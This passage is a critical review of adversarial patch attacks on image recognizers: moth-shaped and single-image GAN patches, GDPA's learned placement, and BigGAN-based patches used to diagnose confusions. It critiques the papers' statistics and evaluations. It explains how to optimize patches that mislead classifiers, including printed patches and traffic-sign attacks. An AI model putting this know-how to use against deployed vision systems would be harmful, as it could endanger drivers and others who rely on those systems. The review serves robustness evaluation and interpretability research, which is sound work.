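Yakura and colleagues do not report a test with ordinary moth images, although their GAN could have generated them before the adversarial training began. This omission matters less than it would for PS-GAN, because an ordinary moth might hide part of a stop sign but is unlikely to make the classifier label it "Speed Limit 80" in particular.

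### What happens when the moth moves

To test how much position mattered, Yakura and colleagues took each successful image from the ImageNet test, moved the moth to ten random places and counted how often the recognizer still gave the target label. Moths from the patch-based method still worked more often, and in many different places, while those from the position search mostly worked only near their original place. Yakura and colleagues describe the success rate as roughly comparable to that of Brown and colleagues' patch, which they put at about 20% when the patch covers 3% of the image. Their own 64-pixel moths cover 4.6%.

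They then shifted the centre of a moth to each pixel of the image and drew a heatmap of the target label's probability. For small moths from the position search, the probability was high only in limited areas near the regions that Grad-CAM marks as most important, although the search had not used Grad-CAM. This supports Liu and colleagues' placement rule, but the evidence again comes from selected examples.

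Yakura and colleagues conclude that there is some trade-off between a moth's success at its best position and its success after being moved. The relocation test probably exaggerates this trade-off, because it includes only moths that had already succeeded, and the position search had succeeded on harder pairs where the patch-based method failed. Moths for those pairs may work at few positions whichever method makes them. A fairer comparison would use only the pairs that both methods solved.

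The better method depends on what the test is for. The position search comes closer to the worst case for a given image. For a printed moth, the patch-based method is more realistic, because the moth's place in the picture changes whenever the camera moves.

### Training on a single image

PS-GAN and the moth generator both need a collection of pictures to train on. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, trained only on the photograph under attack. They used a series of small GANs, trained on versions of the photograph at increasing resolution, and each GAN adds detail to the patch made by the one before. A further loss term keeps the patch similar to the pixels it covers. Every photograph needs its own training run, so 100 test images took 100 runs. The patches were 40 pixels wide, less than 2% of the image, and Inception-v3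 mislabelled 99.58% of the patched images.

Their transfer results are harder to interpret. GoogLeNet, which they had not used in training, mislabelled 99.25% of the patched images, with rates between 99.19% and 99.36% for each of the ten classes. Luo and colleagues don't report its accuracy without a patch. The extended version, *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021), gives a rate of 97% on GoogLeNet for Brown and colleagues' patch, but only 57% on Inception-v3. Rates this high and uniform could mean that GoogLeNet was already mislabelling most of these photographs.

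### Does a natural appearance make the test harder?

A natural-looking patch is usually an easier test for the recognizer. As Liu and colleagues let their patches depart further from the seeds, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 12.5% to 10.9%, 7.8% and finally 1.5%. On ImageNet, loosening the limit lowered accuracy from 25% to 4.7%. An unrestricted search can choose any pattern, including all the natural-looking ones, so restricting appearance can't make the best possible patch stronger. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) makes a similar argument. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage to traffic signs, also found that attacks succeed more often as the sign looks less like the clean one.

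Bai and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On Inception-v3, their inconspicuous patches succeeded in 99.6% of cases, compared with 88% for PS-GAN's patches and 48% for those of Karmon and colleagues. But Bai and colleagues trained each of their patches on the same image they tested it on, which is a large advantage regardless of how the patch looks.

A natural appearance makes a patch harder for people to notice, which matters if someone inspects the images or the signs. It may also help the patch evade automatic checks, since *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches optimized only for effect as conspicuous and easy to detect. Natural-looking patches are also useful to evaluators because scrawls and insects appear on real signs, so failing on them is a more plausible weakness than failing on a psychedelic sticker. But the generated versions are selected for their effect,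 so their success rate is weak evidence of how often real scrawls or insects cause errors.

The evidence that these patches look natural is thin. Liu and colleagues showed example pictures and limited how far each patch could differ from its seed, but did not ask people to judge the results. Yakura and colleagues relied on their patches' resemblance to moths. Their only test with people used sound instead of images. In it, 25 listeners heard spoken words with adversarial birdsong added, and none found the clips suspicious.

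Luo and colleagues collected 102 answer sheets on which participants marked every image that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. Participants marked 94% of the images with Brown and colleagues' patch, 90% of those with a PS-GAN patch, 37% of those with Luo and colleagues' own patch and 12% of the untouched photographs. By this measure, PS-GAN's patches were only slightly less noticeable than Brown and colleagues' patch, which they were meant to improve on. The test may be unfair to PS-GAN, because a scrawl that stands out in an ImageNet photograph might go unnoticed on a street sign, and because Luo and colleagues developed a rival method. Participants also knew to look for patches, unlike a passing driver.

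Two of PS-GAN's developers later worked on *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The team reviewed 20 papers that described their attacks as natural or stealthy, and found that 11 reported no experiment to support the claim. They then had 126 people rate the naturalness of simulated images of cars with adversarial patterns on a scale from 1 to 5. The most natural attack averaged 2.77, against 3.93 for clean cars. Distance, lighting and viewing angle also changed the ratings, and could reverse which of two attacks was rated more natural.

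Newer papers test their claims more often. For *IAP*, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared patched images with clean ones. They picked out the patched image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% of the time when an older method made the patch.

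## A generator that chooses both pattern and place (GDPA, 2021)

PS-GAN places every patch by a fixed rule, and the moth generator needs a new search for every photograph. For their method, GDPA, Li and Ji trained a single network that takes in an image and outputs both the patch's pattern and its position. They expected this to help because recognizers rely on different regions in different images, so the weakest spot varies. The results support learned placement over random placement, but a single well-chosen position for all images could also explain most of the advantage on faces.

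### From the image to the attacked image

The generator begins with an encoder, a convolutional network that turns the image into a list of features. Two single-layer networks, called heads, both use these features. The pattern head outputs three colour values for each pixel of the patch, and the location head outputs the patch's position as two numbers, one for each axis. Training adjusts the encoder and both heads together, so the pattern can suit its location.

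Both heads end in the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If z is the location head's raw output for one axis, the position on that axis is

l = tanh(z/β)

where 0 is the centre of the image and β is a constant that Li and Ji set to 3,000. For the pattern, they halve the tanh value and add 0.5, which gives a valid brightness between 0 and 1.

The program then puts the pattern in the middle of a canvas of zeros as large as the image. It also makes a mask with ones in the same central square and zeros elsewhere. It shifts the canvas and the mask by the same amount, multiplies the mask by a visibility weight α and applies the usual pasting formula. On photographs of faces, patches covering 5 or 10% of the image were almost as effective at α = 0.6 as at full strength.

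A simpler design would have the network generate the whole canvas, so the pattern would not have to be shifted into place. Li and Ji tried this, and attack success fell from 46.3% to 24.9% on faces and from 96.3% to 63.8% on ImageNet. They suggest that the larger output is harder to optimize. For a patch 23 pixels wide, the pattern head outputs 1,587 numbers. A full canvas needs 150,528, of which only those under the mask affect the result for a given image.

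### How a gradient moves a patch

The recognizer stays fixed during training. The program pastes patches into 32 images at a time and calculates the recognizer's cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct label. It then changes the generator's weights to raise this loss. For a targeted patch, it instead changes the weights to lower the loss calculated for the target label.

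The program has to know how each weight affects the loss, and it finds out by multiplying the effects of successive steps. For the position l, the pasting formula gives

∂L/∂l = Σ ∂L/∂x_adv · [(p − x)·∂m/∂l + m·∂p/∂l]

with the sum over all pixels. The first term in the brackets measures what happens at the patch's border, where a shift covers some of the photograph and uncovers some. The second measures how the pattern slides inside the patch. If the program rounded the position to whole pixels, both derivatives would be zero almost everywhere, and the location head would learn nothing. Yakura and colleagues faced this problem with their moths and turned to trial and error.

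GDPA uses bilinear sampling, a method from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). After a shift by a fraction of a pixel, each new pixel value is a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. In a single row, a point a fraction f of the way from a pixel with value a to its neighbour with value b gets (1 − f)·a + f·b. If a is 0.2, b is 0.8 and f is 0.25, the new value is 0.35, and moving a tenth of a pixel further raises it to 0.41. The slope is b − a, or 0.6, so the program can calculate whether a small shift would help.

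Bilinear sampling can slightly darken the patch's border. After a shift of half a pixel, the mask weight there is 0.5, and the sampler has also averaged the pattern with the zeros around it. A white patch on a white background then gets a thin grey outline with a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Padding the pattern with copies of its edge pixels instead of zeros avoids this.

A more serious limit is that the gradient depends only on neighbouring pixels. If a patch lies on a cheek, the gradient shows whether to move it slightly left or right, but gives no direct information about an eye 40 pixels away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes the gradients of bilinear sampling as poor and proposes sampling several points around each position instead. The problem may affect GDPA less than a search on one photograph, because GDPA's location head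 learns from thousands of images where the important features lie at different distances from the patch. Even so, training could settle on a good position and miss a better one elsewhere.

### How far the patch can move

Li and Ji's printed formula for the shift doesn't match their description of the results. It multiplies l by half the patch's width, so a 50-pixel patch could move at most 25 pixels from the centre, but it would have to move 87 to reach the edge of a 224-pixel image. Yet their appendix describes patches that end up in the corners. It also describes a test of 25 fixed positions, with l at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on each axis. By the printed formula, the 32-pixel patches in that test would all be centred within 13 pixels of the image's centre on each axis and would overlap one another, which is hard to reconcile with a map of positions across the face.

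The simplest explanation is a misprint, with the patch's width in place of the image's. Li and Ji used the software library PyTorch, whose standard function for such shifts also measures them in half-widths of the image. Under this reading, a patch at l = 1 would move 112 pixels, putting its centre on the image's edge. In a corner, only a quarter of a 50-pixel patch would remain visible, so a patch listed as 5% of the image would cover about 1.2%. If the code instead scales l by the free space, 87 pixels, the whole patch stays in view. The paper does not specify which scaling the code uses, so anyone comparing results with GDPA should check how much of each patch is inside the image.

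The constant β determines how easily the patch reaches those extremes. With β = 3,000, the location head must output about 1,650 to give l = 0.5. With β = 100, the same output gives a value indistinguishable from 1. The tanh curve is flat there, so the gradient almost vanishes and the patch stays in the corner. Li and Ji tested six values of β on faces, with patches covering 5% of the image. The success rate was 15.6% at β = 100, 20.8% at 500, 88.2% at 1,000, 88.4% at 3,000, 88.1% at 5,000 and 87.9% at 7,000. A user who picked 500 could mistakenly conclude that the recognizer was fairly robust because the patches had stuck in the corners.

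### A grey square first, or no search at all

Li and Ji compared GDPA with two methods that optimize a patch's pixels directly. One is the rectangular occlusion attack, which Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik introduced in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019). It slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position where the recognizer's loss is highest, then optimizes a pattern at that position.

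Wu and colleagues separated the two steps to save time. For example, a 70-pixel square moved 5 pixels at a time has 31 × 31 = 961 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, so optimizing a pattern for 50 steps at every position would take 48,050 gradient calculations per photograph. Testing a grey square at every position instead takes 961 ordinary passes through the recognizer, followed by 50 gradient calculations at the chosen position. A faster version tests the grey square only where the gradient of the loss is largest, at 30 positions on faces and 10 on traffic signs.

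Li and Ji point out a weakness in this shortcut, which is that the best position for a grey square may not be the best for the finished pattern. A grey square only hides part of the image, while an optimized pattern can also add false features, which may work best elsewhere. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, had already optimized a patch's location along with its content, but without a generator that could handle new images in one pass.

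The other method, LaVAN by Karmon and colleagues, does not search for a position. It raises the raw score of the target label while lowering that of the label that currently scores highest. For their single-image patches, Karmon and colleagues chose places near the corners to leave the main object uncovered. GDPA has no such restriction. On faces, its patches often resembled eyes, noses or mouths and lay close to the real ones.

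This difference affects how to interpret a successful attack, because a patch over someone's eyes removes much of what identifies the person, whatever its pattern. The first stage of the rectangular occlusion attack could serve as a control, since it measures the effect of a plain square at the most damaging position. Li and Ji's tables don't include this measurement, so they can't show how much of GDPA's success on faces comes from the pattern.

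### Faces, traffic signs and ImageNet

The face test uses photographs of ten people from VGGFace, a large collection of celebrity portraits. Li and Ji followed Wu and colleagues in choosing the people and divided the photographs into 3,178 for training, 922 for validation and 470 for testing. The recognizer, a variant of VGG16, labelled 465 of the test photographs correctly (98.94%).

The traffic signs come from LISA, a collection of American road signs. The selection has 16 kinds of sign, with 3,509 training and 1,148 validation images of 32 × 32 pixels. The reported success rates seem to come from the validation images, although the appendix gives the test set as 40 stop signs. With 40 images, every rate would be a multiple of 2.5%, but the reported rates include 39.6% and 64.1%, which are possible with 1,148 images. Testing on the validation images would also explain why Li and Ji list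 the recognizer's clean accuracy as 98.7%, its validation score, when it recognized all 40 stop signs.

For ImageNet, they trained the generator on 10,000 photographs, ten from each class, and used the 50,000 validation photographs for evaluation. The recognizer was VGG19, with a clean accuracy of 72.4%. The table shows untargeted success rates in per cent:

| Images | Share covered | LaVAN | Grey-square search | GDPA, random place | GDPA, learned place |
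|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1% | 31.9 | 38.3 | 35.4 | 46.3 |
| Faces | 2% | 42.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 76.4 |
| Faces | 5% | 56.3 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 88.4 |
| Faces | 10% | 92.0 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 33.4 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Traffic signs | 2% | 58.7 | 63.0 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| Traffic signs | 5% | 85.1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 91.3 |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
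| ImageNet | 1% | 89.2 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 92.8 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| ImageNet | 5% | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet | 10% | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Including the targeted tests, GDPA with learned placement had the highest rate in 20 of 24 comparisons. Its clearest lead over the grey-square search was on faces at 2%, where the share of photographs that misled the recognizer was 12 percentage points higher. On ImageNet, the rates are so close to 100% that they hardly separate the methods, especially for larger patches. If these rates count all images, a patch with no effect would score 27.6%, because VGG19 mislabels that share of the photographs without any patch.

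The targeted results support the objection to the grey square. At 1% on ImageNet, the grey-square search beat LaVAN by nearly 6 points when any wrong label counted, but trailed it by 5 when the label had to be "tench", a kind of fish. Traffic signs show the same reversal at 1, 2 and 5%. This fits the idea that a grey square finds places where hiding the object hurts recognition, and that such places are less useful for producing one particular label. On faces, the grey-square search led in both tests, perhaps because the features that identify a person are also the best ones to replace with someone else's.

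GDPA's targeted rates on faces, which were 50.5, 83.4, 95.5 and 99.8% for the four sizes, need a correction. All four are higher than its untargeted rates, although a targeted test should normally be harder. The target was "Aamir Khan", one of the ten people, and roughly a tenth of the test photographs show him. Counting those photographs as successes would raise the rates by as much as 10 points. Subtracting 10 points puts all four below the untargeted rates.

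### Were the other methods run for long enough?

Li and Ji gave LaVAN and the rectangular occlusion attack 50 optimization steps each. That is within the range Wu and colleagues used for the occlusion attack, but Karmon and colleagues allowed LaVAN up to 10,000 steps for a single image.

The results suggest that 50 steps were too few for LaVAN. With patches covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph, the targeted version succeeded on 99.7% of images and the untargeted version on 97.8%. Photographs of tench make up only a thousandth of the set, too few to explain the difference. Nearly all of the successful targeted patches would also have counted as successes in the untargeted test, so a thorough untargeted search should have done at least as well.

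LaVAN's strength also varies within the paper. In another experiment, its patches covered 1% of the image and lowered an ordinary ImageNet recognizer's accuracy from 76.6% to 41.4%. They therefore succeeded on 46% of the images first labelled correctly, compared with 89.2% in the table. The recognizers probably differ, since VGG19's clean accuracy was lower, but a gap this wide makes LaVAN an uncertain baseline.

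Li and Ji may also have compared different kinds of patch. Their description of LaVAN matches its version for reusable patches, which uses one pattern for all images, while GDPA generates a new one for each. Comparing learned with random placement within GDPA avoids most of these problems, because the rest of the method is the same.

### How much does the learned place add?

Learned placement did better than random placement for every patch size and every set of images. On faces, with patches covering 2% of the image, it raised the attack success rate by 17.6 points, or about 83 of the 470 photographs, which is far more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, with patches covering 1%, the gain was 10 points for targeted attacks and 4.7 points for untargeted ones. The untargeted gain cut the failure rate by more than half, from 8.4% to 3.7%.

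Part of this gain comes from fitting the pattern to the one position the generator chooses, whereas a pattern placed at random has to work wherever it lands. To separate this effect from that of better positions, an evaluator could train patterns for random positions and then move them to the learned ones. Fendley and colleagues did something similar with salient positions and found gains of only 1 to 8 points.

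Li and Ji also tested 25 fixed positions, using each one for every face while still generating a new pattern for each photograph. The best positions were around the eyes, and the best single one reached 73.9% with patches covering 2% of the image. Random placement had reached 58.8%, and a learned position for each photograph reached 76.4%. One good fixed position therefore accounts for about 15 of the 17.6 points gained over random placement, and choosing a separate place for each face adds 2.5, or roughly 12 photographs. The comparison slightly favors the fixed position because it is the best of 25.

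The test of β leads to a similar conclusion. When β was 5,000 or 7,000, the patches stayed close to the centre in most photographs. The attack still succeeded 88.1% and 87.9% of the time, respectively, compared with 88.4% at the chosen setting and 82.7% with random placement. The 470 photographs are cropped to the face, so a central patch probably always covers something important.

Photographs with objects in varied places would better test whether placement adapts to the image. ImageNet has such photographs, but Li and Ji ran the fixed-position test only on faces. For ImageNet, the comparison with random placement can't show whether the generator locates the object or has learned to avoid the edges. An evaluator could check by shifting each photograph 40 pixels and measuring whether the chosen position moves with it.

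### The time saved and the time spent

GDPA took 2.76 seconds to make patches for all 470 face photographs, or about 6 milliseconds per photograph. An ordinary gradient attack with 50 steps took 108 seconds. The rectangular occlusion attack took 129 seconds in its faster version and 249 seconds with the full search. These times do not include training the generator.

Training GDPA took 30 passes through the 3,178 photographs, or about 95,000 gradient calculations. Direct optimization with a 50-step attack on the 470 test photographs needs only 23,500. By this rough count, GDPA starts to save computation after about 1,900 photographs, or 6,000 on ImageNet, where the training set is larger. The real thresholds would be somewhat higher because each training step also passes through the generator. For a single test of a few hundred images, direct optimization takes less computation. GDPA is more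 useful when someone constantly needs new patches, as when training a recognizer to resist them, which was one of Li and Ji's aims.

The amount of training also multiplies. Each patch size needs its own generator because the pattern head has a fixed number of outputs. Each target label needs its own too, and so does each recognizer, because the generator is trained using that recognizer's gradients. The targeted and untargeted tests at four sizes on three sets of images required 24 generators, counting only those with learned placement.

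All these results are also white-box, because Li and Ji tested each generator's patches on the recognizer it had trained against. The results can't show how well the patches would work on an unfamiliar recognizer.

### New images that resemble the old ones

In all three tests, the generator had trained on images similar to the test images, showing the same ten people, the same 16 kinds of traffic sign or the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. For faces and traffic signs, it used the same training images as the recognizer. The test images were new, so memorizing patches would not have been enough. But training on cropped portraits gives a generator no examples of small faces at the side of a street scene.

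Direct optimization doesn't have this weakness, because it starts over on every image. If GDPA fails on an unusual photograph, the recognizer may be robust there, or the generator may have produced a poor patch. Only another attack on the same photograph can distinguish the two. The problem is greatest when an evaluator compares familiar and unfamiliar images, because a generator that is weaker on unfamiliar images would make the recognizer look more robust on them.

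### One pass may miss the worst patch

An attack that optimizes a patch for one image can keep adjusting it until the label changes, but GDPA generates its patch in one attempt. Its training also doesn't directly maximize the number of errors. As with PS-GAN, the loss can improve when errors become stronger on images the recognizer already mislabels, so training can strengthen those errors instead of producing new ones on images that are harder to attack.

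GDPA was much weaker in an independent test than in Li and Ji's tests. In *DIFFender*, a paper on defences, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried four patch attacks on undefended ImageNet recognizers, using 512 photographs that the recognizers had first labelled correctly. Under GDPA, Inception-v3 still labelled 64.8% of them correctly, and Swin-S, a more recent transformer network, 78.1%. Brown and colleagues' method left 0% and 1.6% correctly labelled, and LaVAN left 8.2% and 3.5%, although both methods chose positions at random. A fourth attack, which only searched for good positions for realistic stickers, also did more damage than GDPA, leaving 39.8% and 51.6%.

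GDPA's success rates in this test were thus 35 and 22%, compared with at least 96% on VGG19. The generators were probably poorly fitted to these newer recognizers. The recognizers may instead resist generated patches better, but the two direct attacks misled them almost every time. A poor setting of β alone can cause a failure of this size, as the drop from 88% to 21% on faces showed, and Li and Ji's value of 3,000 may not suit every network.

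Random placement has also remained common. *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), another paper on defences, describes a single square patch of random size and position as the most common setting. An evaluator who uses GDPA can guard against a weak generator by running a direct attack on a sample of the same images. The evaluator could also start from the generated pattern and position and optimize the pixels for a few dozen more steps. If an image's label changes only after those steps, the generator's single pass had overstated the recognizer's robustness on that image.

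## Recognizable patches that reveal what a recognizer confuses (BigGAN, 2021 to 2023)

PS-GAN, the moth generator and GDPA all require training a network against the recognizer. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, instead took a trained image generator and adjusted only its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it produces an image. They also wanted the patches to help explain the recognizer's mistakes. A patch that looks like coloured noise shows that a recognizer can fail but gives little hint of why. If the patch shows something people can describe, such as coloured circles, the description suggests a hypothesis about the recognizer that anyone can test with ordinary photographs. Their own tests of this kind were promising but informal. In later work, the same group found many confusions between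 similar classes and far fewer between dissimilar ones, and found that the patches were quite difficult to interpret correctly.

### Adjusting a finished generator

The generator is BigGAN, a GAN that can produce an image of any ImageNet class. It turns random numbers and a class label into a coarse grid of activations, then enlarges and refines the grid block by block into an image. Searching over pixels can produce any speckle, whereas a change to a middle block's activations passes through later blocks trained to produce photographs, so it tends to appear as a different shape, colour or texture.

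Casper and colleagues use gradients to search for the change, which they call δ, while keeping the weights of the generator and the recognizer fixed. This avoids training a generator first, but every new patch requires its own search. They tried three ways of inserting the change into an image.

In a patch attack, BigGAN generates a square picture, and the program pastes it at a random position in a natural photograph. The square covers 1/16 of the image, or 56 × 56 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

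A region attack changes part of a scene while BigGAN is generating it, rather than pasting a patch onto a finished image. In one layer, the attack replaces a square block of activations, across all channels, with values found by the search. The block covers 1/8 of the layer's grid and stays in the same place throughout the search. The remaining layers process the inserted values together with the rest of the scene, so the new feature blends into its surroundings without a hard edge. The method works only on generated scenes, because a photograph has no generator activations to replace.

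A generalized patch puts such a feature back into photographs. To make one, the program computes the absolute difference at every pixel between the generated scene with and without the region attack, then blurs the result to reduce the influence of isolated pixels. It cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most, whatever shape they form, and this patch can be placed anywhere in any other image. The patch omits the weaker changes in the rest of the scene, which may have contributed to the original effect.

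Square patches were generally the most successful of the three, and most of the measurements concern them.

### What each term in the loss prevents

The search looks for the δ that minimizes

E[L_xent(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + L_reg(A(x, δ, t, l))]

The first part is the toaster patch's objective, except that A now runs the generator with the change δ to make the attacked image. C is the recognizer, y is the target label and L_xent is the cross-entropy loss. The second part is new:

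L_reg = λ₁·TV + λ₂·L_fake + λ₃·H − λ₄·L_target

Every attack includes a penalty on total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6. The penalty is therefore larger for speckle and fine stripes than for a single clean edge.

The other three are optional "disguise" terms. To calculate them, the program resizes the patch to a full image and passes it through BigGAN's discriminator and a second classifier. L_fake is high when the discriminator rates the patch as artificial, so it discourages shapes that don't occur in photographs. H is the entropy of the second classifier's output, −Σ p·log p over all classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally. Penalizing high entropy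 discourages patches that don't resemble any particular class.

With only those two terms, the search could produce a good picture of the target, such as a fly for the label "fly". L_target prevents this. It is the cross-entropy for the target label when the second classifier is given the patch alone, and the minus sign makes the search raise it. Lowering the probability of "fly" for the patch alone from 0.5 to 0.01 raises L_target from 0.7 to 4.6. Casper and colleagues used versions of ResNet50 trained to resist faint noise as the second classifier, because these gave patches that were easier to interpret.

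The search settles on whatever class satisfies all the terms, whereas with PS-GAN the user chooses the disguise. This complicates diagnosis. A bird might appear in the patch because bird-like features push the recognizer towards the target, or only because the disguise terms reward any recognizable object. Casper and colleagues left the disguise terms out when they used patches to look for confusions.

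### Seven versions of the method

To find out which parts of their method matter, Casper and colleagues made universal patches for random target classes in seven ways. All seven penalized total variation, used the same random transformations and started from a BigGAN picture.

| Version | Generator | Discriminator term | Entropy term | Target-class term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
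| No generator | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No discriminator | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No entropy | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No target-class term | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generator only | yes | no | no | no |
| Pixel-optimized baseline | no | no | no | no |

They ran each version until it had produced 250 disguised patches. A patch counted as disguised if ResNet50, the recognizer under attack, didn't label it as the target when it filled the whole image. They then averaged the target's probability over 100 source images for each patch.

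For comparison, pasting in natural pictures of the target class gave the target an average probability of 0.0024, and pasting in squares cut from the centre of such pictures gave 0.0018. Both are close to no effect, since a randomly chosen target among 1,000 classes averages about 0.001 without any patch.

This averages over many classes and pictures, so it is better evidence than Brown and colleagues' single toaster photograph that a patch does more than show its target. But it provides little information about the best picture of each class.

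The pixel-optimized baseline had the weakest effect of the seven and the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. A search over pixels is less restricted than one over the generator's activations, so it evidently stopped well short of its best patch. Starting from the activations probably leads more quickly to large, coherent shapes, which survive blurring and rotation better than fine detail does.

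The evidence on realism is weaker, because Casper and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the patches. As a stand-in for human judgment, they used another network's (Inception-v3's) confidence in its own label for each patch. The full method and the version without a discriminator did best. But this measure is biased towards patches trained with the entropy term, which rewards a confident label from a different network. It may barely reflect what the discriminator adds.

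These average confidences also can't be read directly as success rates. Casper and colleagues describe the share of patches with an average above 0.5 as a lower bound on the success rate. That would hold for confidences on single images, but not for averages over 100 images. A patch that gives the target a probability of 1 on 55 images and 0 on the other 45 averages 0.55. If all 250 patches behaved this way, the supposed lower bound would be 100%, but the actual success rate would be 55%.

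### Printed patches and a held-out recognizer

For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 more patches with the full method and printed the 10 with the highest average target probability. They photographed each next to nine objects, including a backpack, a banana and a toaster, after checking that ResNet50 labelled all nine correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the target's probability averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. They report that the patches lost less than half their effect when printed, which implies that the same ten averaged below 0.62 when pasted into images digitally.

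The standard deviation is as large as the average, so the results varied widely, with some photographs near zero and others well above a half. The 90 photographs show only ten patches, so the average is also less certain than it would be with 90 independent results. The standard error would be about 0.03 if the photographs were independent, but about 0.10 if all nine photographs of each patch gave similar results. These patches were the best 10 of 100, so the result applies to selected patches rather than average ones.

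They also tested the patches on an ordinary ResNet50 that was not used in the search. The networks used to make the patches included AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer. Many patches failed on the ResNet50, but a sizable fraction raised the target label's average probability above 0.1, about a hundred times the chance level, though usually too low to make it the top label. The search had also used two ResNet50s trained to resist faint noise, so it included the held-out network's design but not its weights.

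### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper and colleagues tested whether people can learn anything true about the recognizer from the patches. They chose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly, and made patches intended to make the recognizer label any photograph of a bee "fly". They then looked through the patches for anything that resembled a real object. Several contained coloured circles that suggested a traffic light, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The recognizer had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the new one "fly" with 97% confidence.

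A copy/paste attack pastes one natural image into another to cause an unexpected label. It tests whether the features people describe in a generated patch are enough to cause the recognizer's error. People might see coloured circles in the patch when a faint texture between the circles causes the error. A photograph of a traffic light also has circles, but nobody has optimized its texture against the recognizer. If pasting in the photograph causes the same error, the circles, or something else that real traffic lights share with the patch, must be enough to cause it. If not, the description was probably wrong or incomplete.

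The bee photographs also show why the source class matters. Casper and colleagues generated images that make the output for "fly" as high as possible, without starting from a bee photograph. These images contained little that resembled a traffic light. When they did the same for African elephants, they found no extra blue, although inserting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could change the label to "African elephant". Bees and flies share wings, legs and bodies, so a picture of a typical fly mostly contains features that the bee photograph already has. A patch made on bee photographs only has to add the features that change the label to "fly".

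The same tool can also reveal more ordinary associations. Patches for "barbershop" contained the stripes of a barber's pole, which is a sensible clue. Those for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues describe as a harmful bias.

### What the bee photographs leave unproved

Casper and colleagues chose the objects by hand and tried ten natural pictures for each attack, except for one pair of classes. They then showed the 6 source images, out of 50, on which the target's confidence rose most. An object that worked on only those 6 images would look as convincing as one that worked on many more. Their examples therefore show that the recognizer can make the error, but not how often it does.

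The experiment also doesn't control for the choice of picture and photograph. Ten pictures and 50 photographs give 500 combinations, and bees and flies are easy to confuse anyway, so an experimenter who started with umbrellas or teapots might also find a few bee photographs that the recognizer labels as flies. A fairer test would choose the best traffic light and the best of ten unrelated objects on one set of bee photographs, then count the errors for both on a new set.

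Even if the traffic light did best in such a test, the cause could be the colours, the circles, the dark housing or the combination. An evaluator could separate these with a grey traffic light and a row of coloured balls. The group also pasted bees into photographs of traffic lights, but reported in its 2022 follow-up that these images did not cause the intended misclassification. Having a bee and a traffic light in the same image is therefore not enough to produce "fly", and their relative size or position must matter too.

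The researchers call their copy/paste evaluation a proof of concept and ask for more rigorous tests.

### Patches that resemble the target when small

The disguises sometimes fail in ways that the disguise check can't detect. When it filled the whole image, one patch with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane to Casper and colleagues, and the recognizer classified it as one. But the patch also had some of a pufferfish's colours and markings. Shrinking it to patch size may blur the fine details that make it look like a crane and leave the pufferfish-like pattern more prominent.

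The disguise terms and the final check both use the enlarged patch, while the attack uses the small one. The search can therefore find a patch that satisfies the disguise terms when enlarged but looks like the target when small. If people would also see a pufferfish in the small version, "pufferfish" is a reasonable label for the patch, as "toaster" may be for the toaster patch.

Casper and colleagues concede that a patch isn't adversarial to the extent that it resembles its target. They reply that the disguise is usually much more prominent, and that people see a pufferfish in a patch more easily once they know to look for one. The figure of 0.0024 for natural pictures also supports them, since a picture that merely looks like the target has almost no effect at that size. But as with the toaster photograph, this doesn't rule out that the patch exaggerates real features of the target. Any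 test that asks people to name the patch should show it at its pasted size.

### Searching for the objects automatically

Looking through patches by hand is slow, and people may find what they expect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced this step with a program called SNAFUE, which works as follows:

1. It makes synthetic patches for a pair of classes by adjusting BigGAN's activations and keeps the ten strongest.
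2. It passes these and about a quarter of a million natural pictures through the recognizer, a ResNet-18, and records the activations in the layer before the output.
3. It finds the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any picture for which the target is among the recognizer's ten highest-scoring labels.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

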